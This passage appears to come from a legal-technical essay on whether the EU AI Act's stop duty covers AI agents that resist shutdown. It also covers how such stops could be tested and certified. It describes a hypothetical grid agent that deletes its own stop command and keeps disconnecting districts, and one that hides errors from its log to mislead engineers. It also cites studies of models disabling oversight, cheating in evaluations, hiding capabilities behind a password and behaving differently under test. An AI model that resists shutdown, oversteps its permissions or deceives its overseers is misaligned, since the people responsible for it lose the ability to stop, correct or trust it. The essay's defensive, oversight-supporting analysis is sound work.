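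This approach can fail because doing the job may not be the quickest way for the agent to get switched off. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the agent and loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Finishing the job takes five steps, so it is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Frightening the operators into pressing the button takes two steps and works nine times in ten, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.9², or about 7.3, and the agent would do better to frighten them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem, but designers would need either a barrier that the agent cannot pass or operators whom it cannot frighten into pressing the button.

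### Written norms and signed requests

Developers of language models mostly use a simpler method, which is to write down how the model should behave and train it to comply. The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including the ability to correct, retrain or shut down a model. Claude may object openly, as a conscientious objector would, but may not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit models from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own.

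Both texts resemble an absolute priority expressed in ordinary language. They avoid some of the mathematical difficulties because a model trained on many examples can interpret "undermine" sensibly in cases nobody listed. This reliance on interpretation also means that they come with no proof. To measure the effect of such a text, a developer would have to compare two models that differ only in whether their training included it. Biyani and colleagues found low rates of refusal in models from both companies, which is consistent with an effect, but these models also differ from the other models tested in size, data and training methods.

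The same experiments give a better idea of the effect of the equipment around the model. On the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench, giving models a defined stopping procedure and a way to check a request's signature went with a large fall in the share of requests they failed to obey:

| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 0.3% |
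| Qwen 3.8 27B | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fable 5 | 3.7% | 0.1% |

The procedure required no retraining, so a provider could add one like it to an existing agent. However, DeepSeek did slightly worse with the procedure on Terminal-Bench. The check should also help an agent reject false stop orders, but the trials with planted orders ran without it, so they didn't measure how much it helps.

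### From idealised agents to language models

The proofs about utility indifference and absolute priority concern agents with an explicit utility function, and a language model has none that a designer can inspect and edit. The proofs about safe interruptibility concern algorithms such as Q-learning, but developers mostly train language models by a form of policy search. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored better. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. The evolution strategy that disabled its off switch belongs to the same broad family, which is a reason for caution, although language-model training differs from it in many ways.

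Some of these ideas still apply to how developers score attempts at a task during training. If a stopped attempt scores zero, training reinforces behaviour that avoids stops. Following utility indifference, a developer could instead give the stopped attempt the average score of uninterrupted attempts at the same task, provided that the model halted when told to. Being interrupted would then neither raise nor lower the model's score on average.

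In the coin example, an attempt heading for 2 points would receive 10 if somebody stopped it, so the model could learn to provoke a stop whenever it was doing badly. Armstrong's preference for a quantum measurement suggests a remedy, choosing the stopping points at random before the attempt begins so that nothing the model does can affect them. But in real use, overseers stop agents because something looks wrong, and a model trained only on random stops has had no practice with stops of that kind.

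Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted attempts is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a model interferes with its stop mechanism in 50 of 100 attempts and always avoids being stopped, while 15 of the other 50 attempts are interrupted. That leaves 85 finished attempts, and the model interfered in 50 of them, or 59%. If the developer then trains the model to imitate its finished attempts, it will interfere more often than before.

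The training would also have to include stops at every stage of a task. On SWE-bench, Biyani and colleagues found that failures to obey rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, when models more often said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate instead fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

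The off-switch game mainly gives providers of language models a reason to write in the agent's instructions that the engineer sees information the agent lacks, such as which circuits supply a clinic, and that a stop is evidence of a mistake. The model may weigh this properly, but no theorem guarantees that it will. A developer could also try training a language model to be neutral between shorter and longer runs, since this needs only a suitable reward, but the training might teach the model to abandon long tasks early.

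## Whether the EU stop duty covers a system that resists

Providers are free to use these methods, but it is less clear whether the AI Act requires them to guard against resistance. That depends on how a court would read Article 14(4)(e). No court has had to interpret it yet, because the stop duty does not apply before December 2027.

Suppose the software company sells the load-shedding agent with a stop button that writes a line into a settings file. The agent's program checks the file before carrying out each request, and the button passes every test on delivery. But the agent also has a tool that can edit files on the same server. During an overload, the engineer presses stop, and the agent deletes the line and disconnects three more districts.

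The company complied under the passive-system reading of the clause, because it supplied a control that halts a system that does not resist. It breached its duty under what might be called the effective-stop reading, because the engineer could not halt the agent, and it does not matter that the agent itself was the cause.

EU courts interpret a law by its wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to part of the Code, along with two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. Under *effet utile*, courts prefer a reading that gives a text practical effect when the text allows several readings.

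### The case for the passive-system reading

The grammar of the clause favours the narrower duty, because it gives overseers a power and sets no condition on how the system behaves. EU legislators did set such a condition in the machinery regulation, adopted a year before the AI Act, under which a control system must not prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. A court could infer that they left a similar sentence out of the AI Act on purpose.

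The other items in Article 14(4) also seem to describe a passive system. Point (b) concerns automation bias, a human weakness, and the list does not mention systems that deceive their overseers. A separate chapter of the Act deals with models that evade control, so legislators may have assigned that problem to the model's developer and expected only an ordinary stop button from the system's provider.

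Perez writes that the law of stopping has always relied on a distinction between people, who may strategically evade an order, and machines, which "stay inert". The AI Act's drafters probably had this distinction in mind, but a law can apply to things its drafters did not imagine. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that legislators defined AI systems by what they do, so that the definition would not need constant updating. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment, and an agent meets every part of it.

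The machinery tradition also supports the view that the duty covers a system that resists. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop overrides all other machine functions. An inspector would reject a press whose controller could cancel its own emergency stop, whatever the reason. If the AI Act's stop button comes from that tradition, it arguably must also override the system's other functions.

A provider could also rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", and argue that protecting the stop button from the system's own actions is disproportionate. That argument would be convincing for a credit-scoring classifier, which cannot interfere with anything, but much less so for the load-shedding agent. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's risks and level of autonomy, and the company only had to keep the settings file out of reach of the agent's tools.

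Legal certainty is a more serious objection. A provider that breaches its duties under the Act faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and EU law requires that people be able to tell what a rule demands before they are punished for breaking it. This requirement is a good reason not to read detailed rules for resisting systems into one short clause. But it hardly protects a provider whose agent can delete the stop command, because anyone who looks at the agent's permissions can see the defect. Authorities must also consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

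### What it means to enable an overseer

The main argument for the effective-stop reading is that the engineer in the example was not "enabled" to interrupt the agent in any useful sense and could not oversee it "effectively", which the article's first paragraph requires. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models the oversight duty mathematically, interprets Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present.

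The article's purpose supports this. Oversight must prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. Perez cites the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who describes the overseer in this provision as a "fail safe". An overseer does not serve that purpose if the system can override them.

The *effet utile* argument is slightly weaker than it first appears. The clause would still have an effect under the passive-system reading, because most high-risk systems are passive and their overseers would get a working stop button. But that reading would give overseers the least protection against the most autonomous systems, whereas Article 14(3) requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems.

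A company can satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that sends every action of an agent to a human reviewer. A company that provides a stop button the agent can disable does the same.

The automation-bias argument also leaves out point (a) of the list, which requires that overseers be able to monitor the system to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". These words cover an agent that leaves a switching error out of its log, whether the cause is a bug or a trained tendency to conceal mistakes.

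Article 14(2) covers risks that arise during either intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. The risk from an agent's resistance falls under the first case, because the engineer is using the agent exactly as intended when it resists. It probably doesn't fall under the second, because the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour or interaction with other systems, and the agent resists by itself.

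### Recital 73 and its legal weight

Recital 73 in the Act's preamble is the clearest sign that legislators considered a system working against its limits. Under the recital, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has "in-built operational constraints" it cannot override and is "responsive to the human operator". The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers judge whether they should step in, at what point and by what means, and whether to halt a system that is not working as it should.

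A rule about constraints that the system cannot override makes little sense if no system could ever override one. But the drafters may have been thinking of a robot that learns to move outside its permitted area, or a faulty program that exceeds a limit, rather than a system that resists shutdown. An operational constraint also limits what a system does while it runs, whereas a stop ends the run. The requirement to be responsive fits the stop more closely, since an agent that deletes the engineer's command is not responsive.

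The *Recitals* page of INNOQ's online edition of the Act explains that recitals guide interpretation but are not directly binding. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a recital may clarify a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from a law's provisions.

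Recital 73 therefore cannot create a duty to build systems that never resist, but it can help a court choose between two readings that the wording of Article 14 allows. The effective-stop reading fits that wording, since it relies on the ordinary meaning of "enabled" and "effectively".

A court should be more careful with the word "guarantee". Article 14(4) requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and the recital cannot make that duty absolute. A provider might also argue that legislators put the sentence about a system overriding its constraints in the recital because they did not want it to be binding. This is possible, but recitals commonly explain the purpose of a short provision, and this sentence reads like such an explanation.

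The best stop for the load-shedding agent is a gateway that belongs to the network operator, so it is not part of the product that the software company sells. The gateway should still qualify if the company specifies it before the sale, even though the recital uses the word "in-built". Article 14(3) expressly allows measures that the provider identifies and the deployer puts in place, and the article prevails over the recital.

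### Whether resistance is a foreseeable risk

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the system poses in its intended use, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider therefore has to deal with any foreseeable resistance, even if the passive-system reading of Article 14 is correct.

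The published experiments make it hard to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to interfere with attempts to stop it. They cover models from all the leading developers, and several of those developers report similar tests. Perez also cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models tried to disable their oversight and kept up the deception in their answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it.

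Perez warns that such experiments show only that a behaviour is possible, and that nobody has measured how often it happens in real use. Under Article 9, this uncertainty matters mainly when the provider estimates the size of the risk, because the provider has to identify even rare risks. A low rate can still produce failures when many customers use the same agent. Suppose fifty networks use the load-shedding agent and each stops it ten times a year. If the agent failed to obey 0.3% of the time, the highest rate for the two best models in the ShutdownMod trials with a signature check, one or two of the 500 stops would fail each year. At 3.6%, the average for all models on the hardest collection, 18 would fail. These rates come from software tasks and may not apply to a control room, so the provider would need to test its own agent.

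Whether resistance is foreseeable also depends on the system. The provider of an agent that can edit its own controls has reason to consider resistance, but the provider of a credit-scoring classifier does not. If an agent's tools cannot reach the stop control, the foreseeable risks are narrower, such as the agent sending a message that persuades the engineer to delay stopping it.

Article 9(3) limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information. Without changing the model, a provider can reduce the risk that a system resists being stopped by removing the agent's access to the stop control. This weakens the argument that resistance falls outside the limit because no training method reliably prevents it.

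The article also ranks the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual that the agent may occasionally continue after a stop belongs to the last step, so the software company would still have to move the settings file.

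The stop duty is still needed alongside Article 9. A provider can lawfully accept a small remaining risk that the agent will malfunction, and Article 14 exists partly so that the engineer can stop the agent when it does.

### Outside attackers, faults and the agent itself

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack. Its cybersecurity rule concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. An agent that deletes its own stop command is not a third party, so the rule does not naturally cover such a deletion.

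The rule does apply if an outsider causes the resistance, for example by planting a sentence in a maintenance report that tells the agent to ignore stop commands. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* similarly summarises this part of Article 15 as resilience against adversarial manipulation. It is less clear whether the rule applies if another company's agent sends the sentence and no person intended it to, because that company is a third party but may not have attempted anything.

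The robustness rule in Article 15(4) fits better. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies that occur within them or in their surroundings, and providers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. But it is unclear whether resistance counts as an error. An agent that resists because it has learned to finish its tasks is doing what its training rewarded, and its software may be working correctly.

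However, carrying on after a stop command is an error when judged by the system's intended purpose. Recital 75 supports this wider view, since it describes robustness as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from a system's limitations. It also mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when something is abnormal.

| What defeats the engineer's stop | Stop duty, effective-stop reading | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
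|---|---|---|---|
| A bug keeps the program from reading the settings file | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An outsider plants text telling the agent to ignore stops | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| The agent deletes the stop command to finish its task | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered, unless an outsider prompted it |

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that robustness is the closest of the Act's performance measures to what matters in an agent, but that agents are still hard to make robust in practice. This is another reason not to rely on Article 15 alone. A system that is as resilient as possible may still resist occasionally, and Article 15 gives the engineer no power to intervene when it does.

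### How scholars and the Commission treat the question

Scholars who write about agents and the AI Act mostly criticise the law for being unprepared. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that its approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Perez lists how to handle resistance among the questions that the stop clause leaves open. Both criticisms are compatible with a duty that already covers resistance but gives providers little help in meeting it.

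Nannini and colleagues come closer to the effective-stop reading. They count the risk that reinforcement learning will teach agents to evade oversight as a compliance problem under the Act's human-oversight requirements. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. But they do not expect extreme autonomy, and a footnote places systems that change their own goals without outside control in "the domain of science fiction". An agent may resist a stop without changing its goals, however, because stopping would keep it from finishing its task.

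Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not enough to control it, this requirement obliges providers to design for oversight that begins before the agent acts. A stop button is reactive, so by this argument even a perfect one might not satisfy Article 14 as a whole. For the load-shedding agent, the list of circuits it must never disconnect would be a simple anticipatory measure.

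The clause has also come up in an online discussion of Thornley's work on the shutdown problem. A lawyer cited Article 14(4)(e) and noted that the recitals do not explain how the stop button should work technically. The lawyer suggested that policymakers could try to make the clause enforceable, which would be hard, or could require companies to spend enough on research into the problem. Another participant thought Article 14 was a good provision but agreed that it could be more specific. Neither suggested that the clause would not cover a system that resists.

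The European Commission has not taken a position on whether the stop duty covers a system that resists. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission promised further guidelines on the requirements for those systems, but it does not appear to have published these by early December 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the Commission's help desk for the Act called its thinking on them "only preliminary".

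The draft guidelines are still relevant because, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, they say that adding a person to a process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft more broadly and concludes that human involvement never affects classification. On either reading, nominal control does not change how a system is classified, so it would be odd for the Commission to accept it as compliance with Article 14. Any future guidelines would influence national authorities but not bind them, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

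### What the provider would have to supply

The effective-stop reading is stronger. It fits the words "enabled" and "effectively", the purpose of oversight and recital 73, while the passive-system reading relies mainly on what the clause omits and what its drafters probably imagined. A court could still adopt the passive-system reading, particularly in a first case with a large fine, but a provider would be unwise to count on that.

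On this reading, the stop duty requires that the overseer can halt the system but lets the provider choose the method, so the provider does not have to build a corrigible model. An external stop satisfies the clause even if the model would resist given the chance, provided that the stop covers everything through which the agent can act and leaves the system in a safe state. Recital 73 refers to constraints that the system cannot override, which describes an external stop almost exactly.

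A provider could in principle rely instead on a model that always accepts interruption, but it would struggle to show that its model does so. Compliance rates vary with the wording of the request, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, which must therefore rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. The provider of an agent with powerful tools therefore has little practical choice but to use such controls.

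Compliance depends on the model's corrigibility when an external stop alone cannot bring the system to a safe state. The load-shedding agent has a fixed routine to take over from it, but another agent might control a chemical process too complicated for any simple program to shut down safely. Its provider would have to rely on the model to carry out an orderly shutdown after the overseer presses stop, and would need evidence that the model does so. Without that evidence, the provider should probably build a simpler fallback or keep the system off the market.

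The duty would not make the provider liable every time a system successfully resists. Suppose the software company moves the stop to the substations' gateway and tests it thoroughly, but the agent later finds a flaw there that no expert knew about. The company could reasonably argue that the stop was appropriate and proportionate when it sold the system. Once it learned of the flaw, however, it would have reason to consider the system non-compliant, and Article 20 would require it to take corrective action.

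An external stop also does not prevent the agent from misleading the engineer. An agent that cannot touch the gateway can still omit an error from its log or exaggerate the overload, so that the engineer decides not to press the button. Perez points out that such a system can corrupt the evidence behind the decision to stop. Point (a) of Article 14(4) and the passage in recital 73 on helping overseers decide when to intervene suggest that the provider must address this too, for instance by showing the engineer readings directly from the substations alongside the agent's account.

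## How a stop on a resisting system could be tested and certified

Before selling a system, a provider that relies on an external stop has to show that the stop works even if the model interferes. The AI Act leaves most providers to check this themselves.

### Who checks the stop

Article 43 of the Act requires a conformity assessment of every high-risk system before it goes on the market. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to test the stop button. The software company that makes the load-shedding agent checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

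A notified body is an independent organisation that a Member State has designated to assess products. Providers of biometric systems must use one if they have not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Providers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure in the product's own law, which often requires a notified body. If a notified body is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. A notified body may therefore test the stop function of an insulin pump, but it would not test the network agent's.

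A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request, and the Commission reviews it before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Following a cited standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the system does not comply. A provider may choose not to follow the standards, but it then has to show how it meets each requirement.

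The European Commission's request to the standards bodies limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that are covered by the standard, or by the part of it the provider follows. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. If the annex listed Article 14(4)(e) as covered by a clause that describes only an ordinary stop button, an authority would have to prove that an agent able to delete its own stop command was non-compliant. If the annex excluded interference by the system from that coverage, the provider would have to address it separately.

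### What the standards cover so far

A standard on quality management, EN 18286, has already gone through this process. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that wrote it, describe it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as a framework for AI governance and for demonstrating conformity. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so following it does not show that a particular stop works.

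The standard that matters most for the stop duty is still a draft. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency, but it now covers only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*. Oversight has moved to a new Part 3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

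DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers oversight in more detail than the Act does, judging by its table of contents. Providers would identify risk scenarios and a reaction timeframe, and one clause of the draft covers cases where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and "safe state transition", which gets about a page.

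None of the headings mentions a system that interferes with its own stop. The clauses on risk scenarios or safe states could still cover such interference. So could prEN 18228, a separate draft on risk management that went out for comment in CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

An objection to the draft may also come too late for the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the consultation on a draft ends with a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Under this procedure, they could publish Part 3 without considering a comment that it does not address resistance.

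ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. Its scope includes observing a system's state, moving it to another state, transferring control between the system and a person, and verifying that this works. These ideas are useful for a stop, but the scope does not mention systems that oppose the transfer. A newer document, ISO/IEC 42105, extends the specification with guidance on human oversight, according to Genorma's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. Following either document gives no presumption of conformity unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

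### The Spanish guide

Until the standards are ready, some providers may turn to national guidance. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. It recommends that every high-risk system, whatever its level of autonomy, have a mechanism for its "immediate deactivation" and a business continuity plan for restoring the process the system supported. The provider should describe the mechanism in its manuals, and the deployer should run acceptance tests before using the system.

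The guide has little on how to stop a system safely and nothing on a system that interferes with the stop. It illustrates the stop measure with a doctor who validates an insulin pump's dose and an official who validates a grant, but neither interrupts anything. Immediate deactivation would be dangerous in the electricity network without the fixed routine that finishes the load shedding.

AESIA's most useful idea for testing is a "forced error" mode, in which the system is made to produce some wrong outputs in a test environment to find out whether overseers trust it too much. A provider could extend this to the stop by making a test version of the agent carry on after the engineer presses the button, to see whether the engineer notices and what happens next.

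### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can watch people oversee the system and measure how well they do.

A checklist costs little to run and is easy to repeat. One sample item from Langer and colleagues is "There is a stop button that allows the human oversight person to intervene". An auditor could tick this item for the agent that deletes the stop command from its settings file, because the button exists and works on the day of the audit. More items would help, but Langer and colleagues point out that the list has no natural end and could go on to cover the overseer's skills and the maximum length of a shift.

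In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding. This measures the result the law is meant to achieve. But it takes expertise in psychology and several studies, and the results may not apply in another workplace. A provider also has to decide whether to repeat the tests after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding experiments where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

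Some oversight requirements are hard to test because there is no agreed measure of whether they have been met, such as when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. Without concrete standards, a provider can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The technical part of a stop is easier to test, because the substations' records show whether they accepted any more commands from the agent after the engineer pressed the button. Testing whether the engineer would have pressed it in time is harder, because that depends on human behaviour.

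### How many clean trials are enough

Article 9(8) of the Act requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, but it sets no threshold for stops. Suppose the software company decides that the agent may ignore at most 1 stop in 10,000.

If an agent ignores a stop with probability p, it obeys in all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

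| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

Real use would supply this evidence far too slowly. At a combined 500 stops a year, fifty networks would take sixty years to reach 30,000. In a simulator, 30,000 emergencies of ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or 50 hours with a hundred copies running in parallel. Meeting the conditions that the formula assumes is harder.

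The bound on the failure rate depends on whether the trials are independent. In the SWE-chat part of the ShutdownMod trials, each model gave 3,000 responses, 60 for each of 50 recorded sessions. If those responses were independent, seeing no failures would put the failure rate below 0.1%. If all 60 responses in a session always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 50 trials, and the bound would be almost 6%. Even with a correlation of 0.1 within sessions, the 3,000 responses would be equivalent to 3,000 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 435 independent ones, and the bound would be about 0.7%. The software company would learn more from testing 3,000 different emergencies than from testing small variations on 50.

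A provider can also get an unreliable agent through the test by trying enough versions. An agent that ignores 1 stop in 10,000 on average has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If the provider tests twenty equally unreliable versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The provider should keep a record of every test, including failed ones, and test the final version on new cases.

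### Why the next stop may differ from the tests

The bound applies only to situations like those in the trials, and evaluation awareness can make the trials unlike real use. Suppose the model recognises nine out of ten tests and always obeys in those. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it would behave in the control room, so the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The company can't easily correct for this, because it doesn't know which tests the model recognised.

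Random trials can also miss a rare trigger. Perez cites a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a secret password. Thousands of ordinary prompts would almost certainly not have revealed it. In the network, the trigger could be something nobody thought to simulate, such as a stop during a storm with two lines already down.

The firm that trained the underlying model may replace it with a new version, so that the agent no longer runs on the model that was tested. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. A provider could argue that it had planned for model updates. That might be enough legally, but the old test results still would not apply to the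 new model.

Changes to the instructions can matter just as much, as the maths experiment showed. Evidence about the model's behaviour should name the exact model version, system prompt and set of tools, and the company should repeat the trials when any of them changes. The company could reduce this work by contracting for a fixed model version, though it would then have to wait for improvements.

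Evidence about an external stop stays valid for longer. If the gateway at the substations blocks every command from the agent, it doesn't matter whether a new model is more likely to send one. The company would have to repeat the attack tests for a more capable model, which might find a flaw that the old one could not, but it usually wouldn't have to repeat them after changing the system prompt.

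### A test plan for the electricity network

The company should test the gateway and the model separately. If it only tests them together and the agent halts, it cannot tell whether the gateway blocked the agent or the model complied with the stop command.

For the gateway tests, a simple script can replace the real model and send switching requests through every available tool, before and after the stop. Evaluation awareness is not a problem because a script cannot recognise a test. For the behaviour tests, the company runs the real model in a copy of the control room with the gateway left open, so that a request sent after the stop would succeed.

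| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **External stop** | | |
| Inspect everything the agent's credentials can reach | No known route leads to the gateway or the button | Unknown flaws |
| Let a script defy the stop through every tool | The gateway blocks these routes, whatever the model writes | Routes the script did not try |
| Have security experts, and a capable model told to help them, attack the stop | These attackers failed in the time they had | Better attackers, or more time |
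| Cut the button's cable, crash the gateway, trigger an automatic restart | The agent stays cut off during these faults | Combinations of faults |
| Press stop at each stage of simulated emergencies | The fixed routine brings the network to a safe state | Emergencies outside the simulator |
| **Model behaviour** | | |
| Press stop at random moments in varied emergencies | An upper bound on how often this version carries on | Real use, if the model recognised the tests |
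| Press stop when halting looks harmful, or when the model can edit the stop command | A separate bound for each hard case | Hard cases that nobody imagined |
| Compare the agent's log with the substations' records | How often the agent leaves out errors in these cases | Misleading statements that are technically true |

The behaviour trials could consist of ten conditions with 3,000 varied emergencies each. If the agent obeys every time, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for each condition and 0.01% for all ten combined in equal proportions. The company should report the 0.1% figure for the hard cases, because in the combined figure many easy stops could hide a problem in the one condition where the agent has a good argument for carrying on.

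The engineers need a test too. In a simulator, the company could make the agent select the dialysis clinic's district and measure how long engineers take to notice and press stop. An early-warning monitor might help them. In one study that Perez cites, a monitor detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If that result carried over from the study's tasks to a control room, engineers would have about 37 seconds of warning when an agent disconnects a district every ten seconds.

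Suppose the gateway passes every test, but the model carries on after 1% of stops. The company has good evidence that the engineer can halt the agent, and the stop duty probably allows it to sell the system. It must still treat the 1% as a risk under Article 9 and look closely at what the agent can do through messages and logs. If instead the script gets through the gateway, the engineer has no stop that works without the model's cooperation, even if the model obeyed 30,000 stops in testing. Those results only show how one version of the model behaved in the company's simulator.

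The gateway's failure rate and the model's resistance rate can be multiplied only if the two events are unrelated. If the gateway fails once in 1,000 stops and the model resists once in 1,000, multiplying gives both happening together once in a million stops, and the company could support each rate with 3,000 clean trials. But a model that resists by looking for a flaw in the gateway makes the gateway more likely to fail when the model is resisting, so the true figure could be close to once in 1,000.

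The company assesses itself, so the quality of this plan depends largely on how strict the company wants to be. Perez would give deployers access to a system's testing procedures, which the provider must already document but currently has to hand over only to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The network operator could then see, for example, that the company had never tested a stop in the middle of an emergency. Perez would also require the market surveillance authority to investigate credible evidence from a deployer that a system may need stopping, and to decide by a deadline. Both changes seem worthwhile, because the operator has the most to lose from a bad test and knows the network best.

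### A duty to keep a stop at every site

The gateway is only one of the six sites where someone can halt an agent. Perez proposes that whoever controls a site should be legally required to maintain the ability to stop the agent there, and to use it when ordered. A plan drawn up before deployment would bind all of these parties. In an emergency, the supervising agency could order hosting services, computing providers and gateway operators to interrupt a specified activity. The order would have to give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless the agency showed that it was still necessary.

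Perez supports the proposal with the example of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation between antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A network operator whose agent had started a second copy on another company's server would be in a similar position.

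More stop sites also mean more mistaken stops. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of halting the agent wrongly. Fifty networks with one site each would have a total of about one wrongful stop every two years, compared with about three a year if each network had six sites.

An attacker can send a false stop command to any site that accepts real ones. Perez calls for independent authentication, which protects against a stranger with a plausible message but less well against someone with a stolen key. Strict authentication can also block a genuine stop if the right person is locked out. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez also calls for a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. In the network, this could be a switch in the control room that disconnects the gateway.

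Perez's fallbacks would reduce the harm from a wrongful stop. Utilities, hospitals and banks would have to maintain a defined minimum service during an interruption. The network operator would do this by keeping the fixed routine ready. A wrongful stop would then lead to a few minutes of somewhat cruder load shedding instead of a possible blackout. The fallback should therefore be in place before any additional stops.

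Other fallbacks limit the harm an agent can do before a stop takes effect. The law could require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, such as holding a payment or keeping a deleted file recoverable. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them. Perez makes an exception where the delay itself would be dangerous. This covers emergency load shedding, but not the same agent's requests to delete switching records, which could easily wait a day.

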